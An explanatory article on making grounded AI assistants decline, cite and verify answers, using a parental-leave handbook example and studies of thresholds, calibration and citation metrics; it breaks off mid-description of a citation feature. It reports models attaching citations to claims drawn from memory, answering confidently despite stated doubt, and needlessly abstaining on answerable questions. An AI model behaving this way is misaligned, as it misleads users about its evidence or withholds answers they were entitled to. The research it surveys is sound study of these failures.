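# Designing AI Products That Can Decline to Answer: Abstention, Citation and Verification in Grounded Systems

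## Grounded answers, abstentions and confident errors

A grounded AI assistant answers questions from a chosen collection of documents, such as a company's staff handbook or a database of court decisions. A language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to continue text plausibly, writes the answers. When it relies only on its training, such a model will produce a fluent answer on almost any subject, and some of those answers are false. These false answers are usually called hallucinations. Tying the model to documents gives readers something to check its answers against. A grounded answer is one whose factual claims are supposed to rest on identified source passages.

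People sometimes ask about things the handbook doesn't cover. The assistant can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or it can answer anyway. If that answer is false or unsupported and carries no signal of doubt, it is a confident wrong answer. Abstention has drawbacks too, both for the person asking and for the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the assistant.

### From question to displayed answer

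Most grounded assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research. Asked for the year of an obscure court case, a model working from training alone may produce a realistic but wrong year. A RAG system looks the case up and gives the model the record before it writes.

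1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search component ranks passages by shared keywords or by closeness of meaning, and keeps a handful.
3. The model receives the question together with those passages and drafts an answer.
4. The system attaches citations that link claims to passages. Some products also run a verifier, a program or model that tests whether the sources support the draft.
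5. The screen shows the answer with its citations, or a message that the system cannot answer.

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes the World Bank's assistant AVA, which works roughly this way over more than 4,000 of the bank's reports. AVA breaks a question into parts, searches a hierarchical index, drafts an answer and checks the evidence. The user then gets either an answer with clickable citations to the page, or an "I don't know" with a short reason and some ways to rephrase the question. Over 2,200 people in 116 countries used AVA during a five-month trial.

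Finding documents does not guarantee a grounded answer. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) notes that retrieved passages can be stale, irrelevant, incomplete or badly ranked, and the model will write from whatever it receives. Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem while building a human resources (HR) chatbot with the software company SAP, described in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*. The collection held roughly 50,000 articles, many of them near-copies that differed only by region or by the employee's role. The better of their two search methods ranked the correct article first only 22% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a near-copy often contains the same answer, except when the relevant rule varies by region.

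### A question about parental leave

Employees often ask such a system about leave. The ten most frequent questions in the SAP data include how much leave the employee has left and whether maternity leave is paid. Suppose a British company has a staff assistant that answers from the company handbook, and an employee with a four-year-old asks, "How many weeks of parental leave can I take this year, and will I be paid?"

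In Britain the term refers only to time off to look after a child that is separate from maternity and paternity leave, according to *Ordinary parental leave*, guidance from Acas, the public body that advises on workplace rights. Each parent can take up to 18 weeks per child before the child turns 18, and no more than four weeks in any one year. The leave is usually unpaid, but some employers offer pay. The answer to the second half of the employee's question therefore depends on the employer, and a model cannot work it out from its general training.

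Now vary the handbook and keep the question fixed.

| What the handbook contains | A good response | A bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers: four weeks a year per child, the first week on full pay | "You can take up to four weeks this year for each child. The first week is on full pay and the rest is unpaid." Each sentence links to its paragraph. | "Leave questions are outside the scope of this assistant. Please contact HR." |
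| The number of weeks, and nothing about pay | "You can take up to four weeks this year for each child. The handbook does not cover pay during parental leave. Your contract may, and HR can confirm." The first sentence has a link. | "You can take up to four weeks this year, unpaid." One link appears to cover both claims. |
| A chapter on maternity leave, and nothing on parental leave | "The handbook has no section on parental leave. It covers maternity leave, which is a different entitlement. HR can answer this, and you can send them your question from here." | "You can take up to a year, and the first twelve weeks are on full pay." The link leads to the maternity chapter. |

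The bad response in the middle row is the hardest to catch. "Unpaid" looks right because it is true of most employers, and the link beside it is real and supports the number of weeks. If this company pays for a week, the employee may give up leave they could have afforded. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls this error parametric overreliance, in which the model answers from its training when it should have used the retrieved text.

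The maternity mix-up in the last row can easily happen when a system broadens the user's query. In one experiment, Afzal and colleagues had a language model expand "How to request a parental leave?" into three search topics, one of which was maternity leave. This broadening helps when the handbook uses different words for the same thing, but when the handbook has no parental leave section, it gives the model a chapter on the wrong subject.

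### What counts as abstaining

Abstention here means declining to answer all or part of a question because knowledge or evidence is insufficient. Much of the research uses the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as any refusal to answer, including expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. It models the decision as depending on whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident, and whether answering fits human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of when models abstain, also counts answers with caveats and answers to only part of a question. Broad definitions suit a survey or a benchmark, but they are less useful to a product team because the behaviours they group together need different fixes.

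A safety refusal is the clearest case of declining for a reason other than missing information. If the employee asks for a colleague's leave record, the assistant should decline even if it can search a database that contains the record. Adding documents would not change this refusal, although it would resolve an abstention.

A hedged answer ("parental leave is probably unpaid") is still an answer, because it leaves the employee with a belief about their pay, even if a less firm one. A clarifying question postpones the decision whether to answer or decline. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of someone asking how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet prescribed it by body weight. Nobody can answer without the weight, and asking for it is more useful than declining. Similarly, if the company has a handbook for each country, the staff assistant could ask which country the employee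 works in.

A partial answer treats each claim separately. The good response in the middle row of the table, for example, answers on weeks and abstains on pay. In Wen and colleagues' example of what they call partial abstention, the model instead declines to answer a question and then guesses the answer anyway, and readers will tend to remember the guess.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that models do this poorly without help, but that judgement relies on earlier evaluations. One of these, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

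### Supported by the source, and true

A passage supports a claim when a fair reading of the passage establishes the claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this into a test for annotators. A statement s is supported by a set of passages P if an ordinary reader, understanding s as of a given time, would agree that "According to P, s". The wording need not match. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although it never states his age.

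Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not test whether P is right, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. A claim can therefore be false even if P fully supports it.

For example, British employees needed a year's service to qualify for parental leave until 6 April 2026, when they began to qualify from their first day. The government's guidance for employers, *Paternity Leave and Unpaid Parental Leave*, told them to update their handbooks before that date. Suppose the company forgot, and an employee who joined two months ago asks whether they are eligible. The assistant replies that they must wait another ten months and links to the exact paragraph in the handbook. This answer passes the "according to" test because it matches the handbook, but it is legally wrong.

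Even a carefully maintained page can lead to an outdated answer. A copy of the government page *Unpaid parental leave* from before the rule changed lists more than a year with the company as one of the conditions, and gives the new rule in a separate sentence below. RAG systems commonly split pages into short passages before searching them. A system that retrieved the list without that sentence would have an official source for an outdated answer.

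Magesh and colleagues found the same fault in a commercial legal tool while preparing their study. When asked about abortion law, the tool cited a real decision that still stood, but relied on that decision's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. In the study, they scored correctness and groundedness separately. They also use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists usually do, requiring the cited source to be the law that governs the question. They call an answer "misgrounded" if it has the reverse fault, making a correct statement but citing a source that does not support it.

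This limits what abstention can do. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient when it allows a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer may be incorrect. Their definition could hardly require a correct answer, because a working system has no answer key to check against. An assistant built to abstain only when evidence is missing will therefore answer the eligibility question confidently from the outdated handbook. Preventing that error requires someone to correct the handbook.

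### Four outcomes and who bears their cost

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses into right answers, errors and abstentions, and ranks errors as worse than abstentions. For a grounded assistant, it also helps to split abstentions by whether the documents contained the answer.

| Outcome | In the parental leave example | Cost to the employee | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
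| Right answer | Four weeks, the first on full pay, as in the handbook | A moment to check the link | The running cost of the system |
| Wrong answer | "Unpaid", when the company pays for a week | Plans made on false information, perhaps never corrected | Complaints and corrections, sometimes compensation |
| Justified abstention | The handbook has no section on parental leave and the assistant declines | Time spent, and the question still open | HR staff time, and possibly a worse rating |
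| Needless abstention | The section exists and the assistant declines anyway | The same delay, for an answer that was available | HR staff time on a question the assistant should have handled |

Some cases fit more than one row. If the handbook has the section but the search missed it, the model was right to decline given what it received, but the abstention was needless for the employee because the answer was available. The search step is what needs fixing.

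A correct answer can also lack support. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time even when the retrieved text was insufficient. A system that declined whenever the text was insufficient would withhold those correct answers. Whether that is a loss depends on the product. An employee cannot tell an unsupported correct answer from an unsupported wrong one, which seems a strong reason to withhold both in a tool people use because it cites its sources.

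Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. OpenAI tested two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Coverage thus fell from 99% to 48%, and selective risk from about 76% to 54%. The newer model's error rate was 49 percentage points lower, while its share of right answers was only two points lower. Because the models differ in other ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of declining. Scoring by right answers alone would still rank the older model higher, which is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such scoring rewards unwarranted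 guessing.

The person who believes a wrong answer bears the loss first, though it sometimes shifts to the company that provided the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a man had booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that the tribunal found the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and awarded $650.88 in damages, in effect the difference between the two fares. He had to bring a claim to get the money. Many people who lose a similar sum presumably never bring one, and some never learn that the answer was wrong.

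### What declining "without penalty" would mean

When the system abstains, the employee loses the time spent asking and may have nowhere to go next. "Please contact HR", with no name or link, leaves them roughly where they started. An abstention does the employee almost no harm if it arrives quickly, gives them whatever part of the answer the documents support, and passes the rest to someone who can deal with it. Passing a question to a person, together with its context, is called a handoff.

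An operator whose system abstains can get lower user ratings. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people in the United States to judge 18 responses each from a simulated assistant. The responses included true and false answers and, for most participants, a few refusals for lack of an answer, which count as abstentions here. People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 on a five-point scale. The participants had no stake in the questions and never had to act on a false answer, so the experiment measured their annoyance at refusals but not the harm errors can cause. Real users also often rate answers before acting on them.

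Another worry is lost revenue, since annoyed users may cancel or switch to a product that always answers. This is an inference, because Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction and nobody in their study was paying for the assistant. An operator could easily act on it anyway, because a low rating arrives the same day, while a claim like Moffatt's takes more than a year.

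## How a system decides whether to answer

A grounded assistant usually drafts an answer before there is good reason to trust it. Whether to show the draft depends on how likely it is to be right and on how bad an abstention would be compared with an error.

### Chow's reject option

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs L and an abstention costs d, which is less than L. If the draft has probability p of being right, showing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, while declining costs d either way. Showing the draft is cheaper when (1 − p)L < d, which rearranges to:

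p > 1 − d/L

C. K. Chow worked out this rule, the reject option, in papers on character recognition in 1957 and 1970.

If L is 100 and an abstention causes a loss of 20, because the employee has to find the right person in HR and wait, the threshold is 0.80. If the company adds a button that sends the question straight to HR and the loss drops to 5, the threshold rises to 0.95. A product that reduces the loss from abstaining can therefore abstain more often.

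Suppose the staff assistant receives 100 questions. Its chance of being right is 98% on each of 60 questions, 90% on each of another 25 and 50% on each of the remaining 15.

| Cost of an abstention | Threshold | Questions answered | Expected wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 85 | 3.7 | 670 |
| 5 | left at 0.80 | 85 | 3.7 | 445 |
| 5 | raised to 0.95 | 60 | 1.2 | 320 |

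Cheaper abstention saves 225 even if nobody touches the threshold, and raising the threshold saves another 125.

L also varies between questions, so a single threshold for the whole product is a compromise. L might be 10 for a wrong answer about the canteen's opening hours, and with d at 5 the assistant should answer if it is more likely right than not.

Researchers often write the rule with rewards instead of costs. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that turn clinical questions into database queries, gives 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining an answerable question. The threshold is then λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 4 gives 0.80 again. The paper adds that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of drafts scored at 0.9 should turn out right. Most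 of the signals available to a product aren't calibrated to begin with.

### Signals that a draft is right

The signal that takes the least compute is the retrieval score, which measures how closely a passage matches the question. It is available before the model writes anything, so a system can decline early if even the best passage scores badly. But a passage can match the topic without containing the answer. For example, the maternity chapter will score well on a question about parental leave even if it doesn't answer it.

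In a sufficiency test, a second model reads the question and the passages and judges whether they allow an answer. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 deliberately hard cases by hand, including ones where the passages name the subject of the question but leave out the answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. For their working system, the researchers used a smaller, cheaper model that reads the text in chunks and judges it sufficient if any one chunk is enough. This would presumably fail when the answer needs facts from two chunks, such as a number of weeks in one and a pay rule in the other.

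Some test of this kind seems necessary, because retrieved text makes models more likely to answer. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of that drop is appropriate, since the passages did answer some of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient.

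Models sometimes answer correctly from insufficient text, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence instead of declining whenever the text was insufficient. They fed both into a logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts errors from weighted signals, and set a threshold on the result to decide whether to answer. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the open model Gemma's accuracy on answered questions by more than 10% on one dataset when it answered only a small share of questions. On another dataset, where Gemma got only 18% right overall, adding the label didn't help. A product that promises sources may still want to decline whenever the text is insufficient.

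Stated confidence is a number the model gives when asked how sure it is. It works with any model and takes little computation, but the numbers tend to bunch near the top of the scale. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found them nearly saturated in small open models. In a variant called P(True), the system shows the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability the model assigns to "yes". These probabilities also need correction before use. Moon's models scored 0.650 when they used raw P(True) to decide whether to answer, below the 0.750 scored by always declining.

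Measuring agreement between sampled answers takes more computing, because the system asks the model the same question several times and then groups the answers by meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when all the answers agree. Ten answers that split nine to one between "four weeks" and "eighteen weeks" have an entropy of 0.33, and a split of five, three and two gives 1.03. High entropy is a good reason to decline. Low entropy is weaker evidence that the answer is right, particularly in a grounded system, where ten answers based on the same outdated handbook page will all agree.

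An operator with access to the model's internal activity can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to predict whether an answer is right. A verifier's score on the draft can serve as another signal.

Trained abstention teaches the model itself to decide whether to answer. R-Tuning, an early method, fine-tunes a model on examples that mark the questions it cannot answer. TruthRL, a newer method, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The model then produces either an answer or "I don't know", and the operator has no separate score to adjust.

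### The risk–coverage curve

To judge a signal, developers run the system on questions with known answers and sort the drafts from most to least confident. They gradually lower the threshold and plot selective risk against coverage. If the signal is good, the curve starts low and climbs to the system's ordinary error rate at full coverage, whereas a useless signal gives a roughly flat curve because confident drafts are wrong as often as the rest. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so smaller is better. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small RAG models, reports areas between 0.430 and 0.452 for the five abstention policies it compares. Even the lowest of these, an average risk of 43%, is poor, and the policies differ very little.

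A single score gives little information about how well a model abstains. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison sets both models to the same coverage (the share of questions answered) and then compares their risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

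### Setting a threshold on held-out questions

The usual procedure starts with a few hundred real questions that were not used to build the system. People label the right response to each one. The team can then fit a non-decreasing curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, which turns the scores into rough probabilities, and apply Chow's threshold to those. Or it can choose the raw-score cut-off that gives the lowest total penalty on the same questions.

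Fitting the curve takes enough labelled questions, and they need to resemble the ones the system will face. Moon tested the open model OLMo 3 7B with a threshold of 0.75. A curve fitted on 100 labelled questions did worse than always declining, and one fitted on 200 did slightly better. Going up to 2,540 added little. Moon also fitted curves for a wider set of small models on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At the same threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and again did worse than if they had declined them all. For the staff assistant, a threshold tuned on British questions may not work once the company adds a handbook for Germany.

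Conformal methods offer a guarantee. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies one of them, conformal risk control, to answers pooled from several chains of reasoning. In its standard form, the team picks a tolerated rate α, counts the held-out questions that the system answers wrongly at a given threshold (E out of n), and takes the lowest threshold for which

(E + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 200 held-out questions and α at 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. The system then has at most a 5% chance of answering the next question wrongly, provided that question is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning it could just as well have been one of them.

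This guarantee holds only on average, so the system could get questions about pay wrong far more often than questions about holidays. It no longer holds if the handbook or the users change. The 5% target is also a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so a system that answers only 10% of questions meets the target even if half of its answers are wrong.

Some conformal systems delete individual claims that are weakly supported and show the rest. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this with the open model Llama 3.1 8B on 60 questions, repeatedly split into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing.

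| Target | Responses with every claim supported | Claims kept | Responses with anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 61.67% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 89.73% | 41.25% | 61.07% |
| 95% | 96.27% | 11.10% | 20.97% |

The first column may count empty responses as fully supported, as conformal filters normally do, because an empty response contains no unsupported claim. If so, about 83% of the non-empty responses were fully supported at the 90% target and 82% at the 95% target. The stricter target would then have emptied most of the responses without making the remaining ones more reliable.

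The small sample is part of the cause. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) also calibrates on 30 questions, and it extends the test to agents that choose their own searches, including one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. With 30 calibration scores, a 95% target sets the threshold at the most extreme one, so a single unusual question can determine how much every user sees.

### Leaving the decision to the model

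Stating the threshold in the prompt would be simpler, but changing it had little effect on how often models abstained in Moon's test of 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. When told to abstain if their probability of being right was below 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold.

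The models' decisions barely changed with the threshold, even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. When Moon applied the thresholds outside the model, using recalibrated P(True), coverage fell as it should, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always declining.

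Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a fuller prompt that asks for the model's confidence, announces payoffs (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0.4 for "I don't know") and adds a few principles about truthfulness and evidence. Under Chow's rule, these payoffs imply a confidence threshold of 0.70 for answering. In a sensitivity test, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was plainly not following that rule. With these payoffs, it was wrong on 41.8% of the questions it answered. Raising the penalty for an error to 100 should have pushed the threshold above 0.99, yet the error rate stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had by far the largest effect, but it should have stopped the model answering at all. The model still answered some questions, and 28.5% of those answers were wrong.

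The full prompt also did not consistently beat a plain threshold on stated confidence. At the same coverage, its selective risk was lower for Llama 3 8B (51.5% against 57.1%), about the same for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and higher for GPT-5 mini (35.5% against 32.3%). But it avoided the worst result of simpler prompts, a sharp drop in coverage. When the prompt only invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to 29% and Llama's to 0.2%.

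Training seems to work better than prompting, but the reason is surprising. Zhang and colleagues compared three abstention-trained versions of each of three open models with selective answering, where the model always drafts an answer and an outside threshold decides whether to show it. At coverage c, they split the selective risk r into parts:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate before any abstention. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 40 of the 100, including 30 it had got wrong. That leaves 10 errors in 60 answers, a risk of 16.7%. If training also corrects three wrong answers, the risk falls to 11.7%.

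Of the questions TruthRL's models declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong on average. With a threshold on semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL's models had lower risk because their answers were more accurate, and they were no better at choosing what to decline.

So Zhang and colleagues trained the models for accuracy alone and put a threshold on a probe afterwards. At matched coverage, the average risk was 8.1 percentage points lower than with R-Tuning, 9.4 lower than with UCPO (another reinforcement-learning method), and 1.5 lower than with TruthRL. The advantage over TruthRL is fragile because it comes entirely from one of the three models. Control over coverage is a firmer advantage, since an outside threshold can be set anywhere, while retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.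 None of these models had documents to work from, so the result still needs testing in a RAG system.

A small change to the prompt can also undo trained abstention. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.75 the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to at least 93%. A staff assistant's prompt might well include a similar instruction for reasons of style.

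### What reasoning and search do to abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, and counted how often the models declined to answer. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. The study also compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were trained from. When abstention was called for, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They sometimes expressed doubt in their chains of thought and still gave a definite answer. One of the two also abstained less on some maths questions the longer it was allowed to think.

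Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause may lie more in what the models' training rewarded than in reasoning itself, since rewards for verifiably correct answers do not encourage a model to decline. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, a later reasoning model, declined readily on SimpleQA, though those questions have answers. A carefully written system prompt also raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

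Search is especially relevant to grounded products, and it can make models worse at abstaining. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without Wikipedia search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Each unanswerable question had a similar answerable counterpart. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" was paired with a question about tiger cubs. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

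One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. Search did modest harm to most of these models, and their more serious weakness is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without it.

The retrieved passages made a far larger difference. Xie and colleagues separated the passages that seemed to support an answer from those that indicated the question had none. Six of the models correctly abstained on 16–20% of unanswerable questions when given only the first kind, and on 89–99% when given only the second. But passages indicating that a question had no answer made up at most 22% of what the search found, because people seldom write down what isn't known.

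A company can write some of this down itself. The search can then retrieve a handbook line such as "Pay during parental leave depends on your contract; ask HR." The gains may be limited, though. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial passages of this kind per question, correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search ranked the passages too low. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt helped more, raising correct abstention to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%.

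### Needless abstention

Every threshold withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) measured how many right answers one method withholds. The method, Chain-of-Self-Questioning, uses no documents. It has the model list the facts it needs to answer a question and rate its confidence in each. If the average rating reaches the threshold, the model answers from the facts it has accepted. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, answered 817 multiple-choice questions built around common misconceptions.

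| Setting | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no option to decline | 100% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Threshold 0.50 | 94.5% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Threshold 0.80 | 93.7% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| Threshold 0.90 | 87.6% | 10.3% | 8.9% |

At the strictest setting, the models withheld answers to 12.3% of questions, and wrong answers fell by 4.22 percentage points. When the same models had to answer, they got 68.7% of the withheld questions right, so withholding lost roughly two right answers for each error avoided.

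Chow's rule shows when this trade is worthwhile. With L at 100, answering the withheld questions would have produced an average loss of about 31 each, so declining them is better if the loss from an abstention is lower than that. The break-even point is lower for stronger models. GPT-5.5 withheld 8.1% of questions and gave 1.8 points fewer wrong answers, which puts its break-even point at about 22. An assistant built on it would gain almost nothing from the method if each abstention carried a loss of 20, but would clearly gain if that loss were reduced to 5. The method also needs three calls to the model instead of one.

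Other abstentions have little to do with doubt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems that supply some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's response described the unrelated word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

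The researchers then removed the option to decline and asked the declined questions again. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about a third. With a threshold of 0.80, a model should decline a question it has a 66% chance of answering correctly, so at least some of the abstentions were reasonable. But the mere availability of the option had triggered them, and in 40.6% of the cases the model's written reasoning had already reached the right answer.

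The effect was small on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and in a separate test of open models it shrank as the models got larger. It could still affect grounded assistants, because they also have to judge what follows from supplied text, and their prompts often tell them to say when the documents don't contain the answer. If the model drafts an answer first and the system applies the threshold afterwards, the prompt doesn't have to mention the option of declining.

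A log of declined questions doesn't show which ones the system could have answered, so needless abstentions are easy to overlook. Zong and colleagues found them by asking the model for its best guess after each abstention. Under the plain "I don't know" prompt, GPT-5 mini declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. A product team can run the same check on its held-out questions without showing the guesses to users.

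## How claims are linked to source passages

Some systems have the model cite sources as it writes the answer, some add citations once the answer is finished, and others choose the quotations before the model writes anything. These methods tend to fail in different ways.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures that make the methods comparable. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. Recall covers every statement about the outside world, but not remarks about the assistant itself. Even "The Pope is Catholic" counts, because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another.

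Suppose the staff assistant answers the parental leave question in three sentences, citing numbered paragraphs of the handbook.

| Sentence in the answer | Paragraphs cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| You can take up to four weeks this year for each child. | 7.2 (four weeks a year per child) | Yes |
| The first week is on full pay and the rest is unpaid. | 7.3 (first week on full pay), 7.4 (later weeks unpaid), 5.1 (maternity pay) | Yes, 7.3 and 7.4 together; 5.1 is irrelevant |
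| You need to give three weeks' notice. | None | No |

Two of the three statements have full support, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Precision takes more care, because paragraphs 7.3 and 7.4 each support only half of the second sentence. Liu and colleagues give credit for a partly supporting citation if the statement's citations support it fully when read together and none of them does so alone. With F for citations that give full support, P for partial ones that earn credit, and N for all citations:

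precision = (F + P)/N = (1 + 2)/4 = 75%

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. It uses a model to test whether the cited passages support each statement. A citation counts as irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement on its own and the other citations support the statement without it. The extra citation in the maternity paragraph meets both conditions, so precision is again 75%.

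Each measure is easy to game on its own. An assistant that cited the whole handbook after every sentence would score well on recall but very poorly on precision. A useless answer can also do well on both. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores, which is why ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. Omissions don't affect either measure, so if the assistant gave only the first sentence in the table and ignored the question about pay, it would score 100% on both.

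### Markers written by the model

The simplest method gives the model the question, a few numbered passages and an instruction to cite them. The model returns ordinary text with a passage number after each sentence. ALCE's passages are 100 words long, which keeps them quick to check, and its prompt includes two worked examples. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the ChatGPT of early 2023 reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision, compared with 10.6% and 15.4% for the small open model LLaMA 13B.

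A citation marker is text that the model predicts like any other word, so it can have the wrong number, be in the wrong place or be missing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on questions about clinical guidelines and found several such errors. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where a reader can't tell which claims they cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes added a closing summary with no citations.

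A correctly placed citation marker doesn't show that the model used the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by replacing a fact, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original fact had taken it from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that gave a clear result came from memory. The four larger models put a citation on 89–100% of these claims, about as often as on claims they had taken from the passages.

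The rate also depended on how far off the false date was. For the open model Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. Distrusting an absurd date is reasonable in a history quiz, but in a staff assistant the same habit would do most harm at companies with unusual rules, since the model might state the national norm and cite the company paragraph that differs from it. Abbas and colleagues tested only small open models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the models behind commercial products.

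### Locations returned as data

Anthropic (2025) introduced a feature called Citations for developers who build on its Claude models. Many of them had been writing long prompts that asked for sources, with inconsistent results. The documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, describes a process in which the system handles the references:

1. The developer sends the documents along with the question and switches citations on for all of them.
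2. The system splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Developers who want different units can send their own blocks of text, which the system leaves as they are.
3. Claude writes the answer and records its citations in a fixed internal format.
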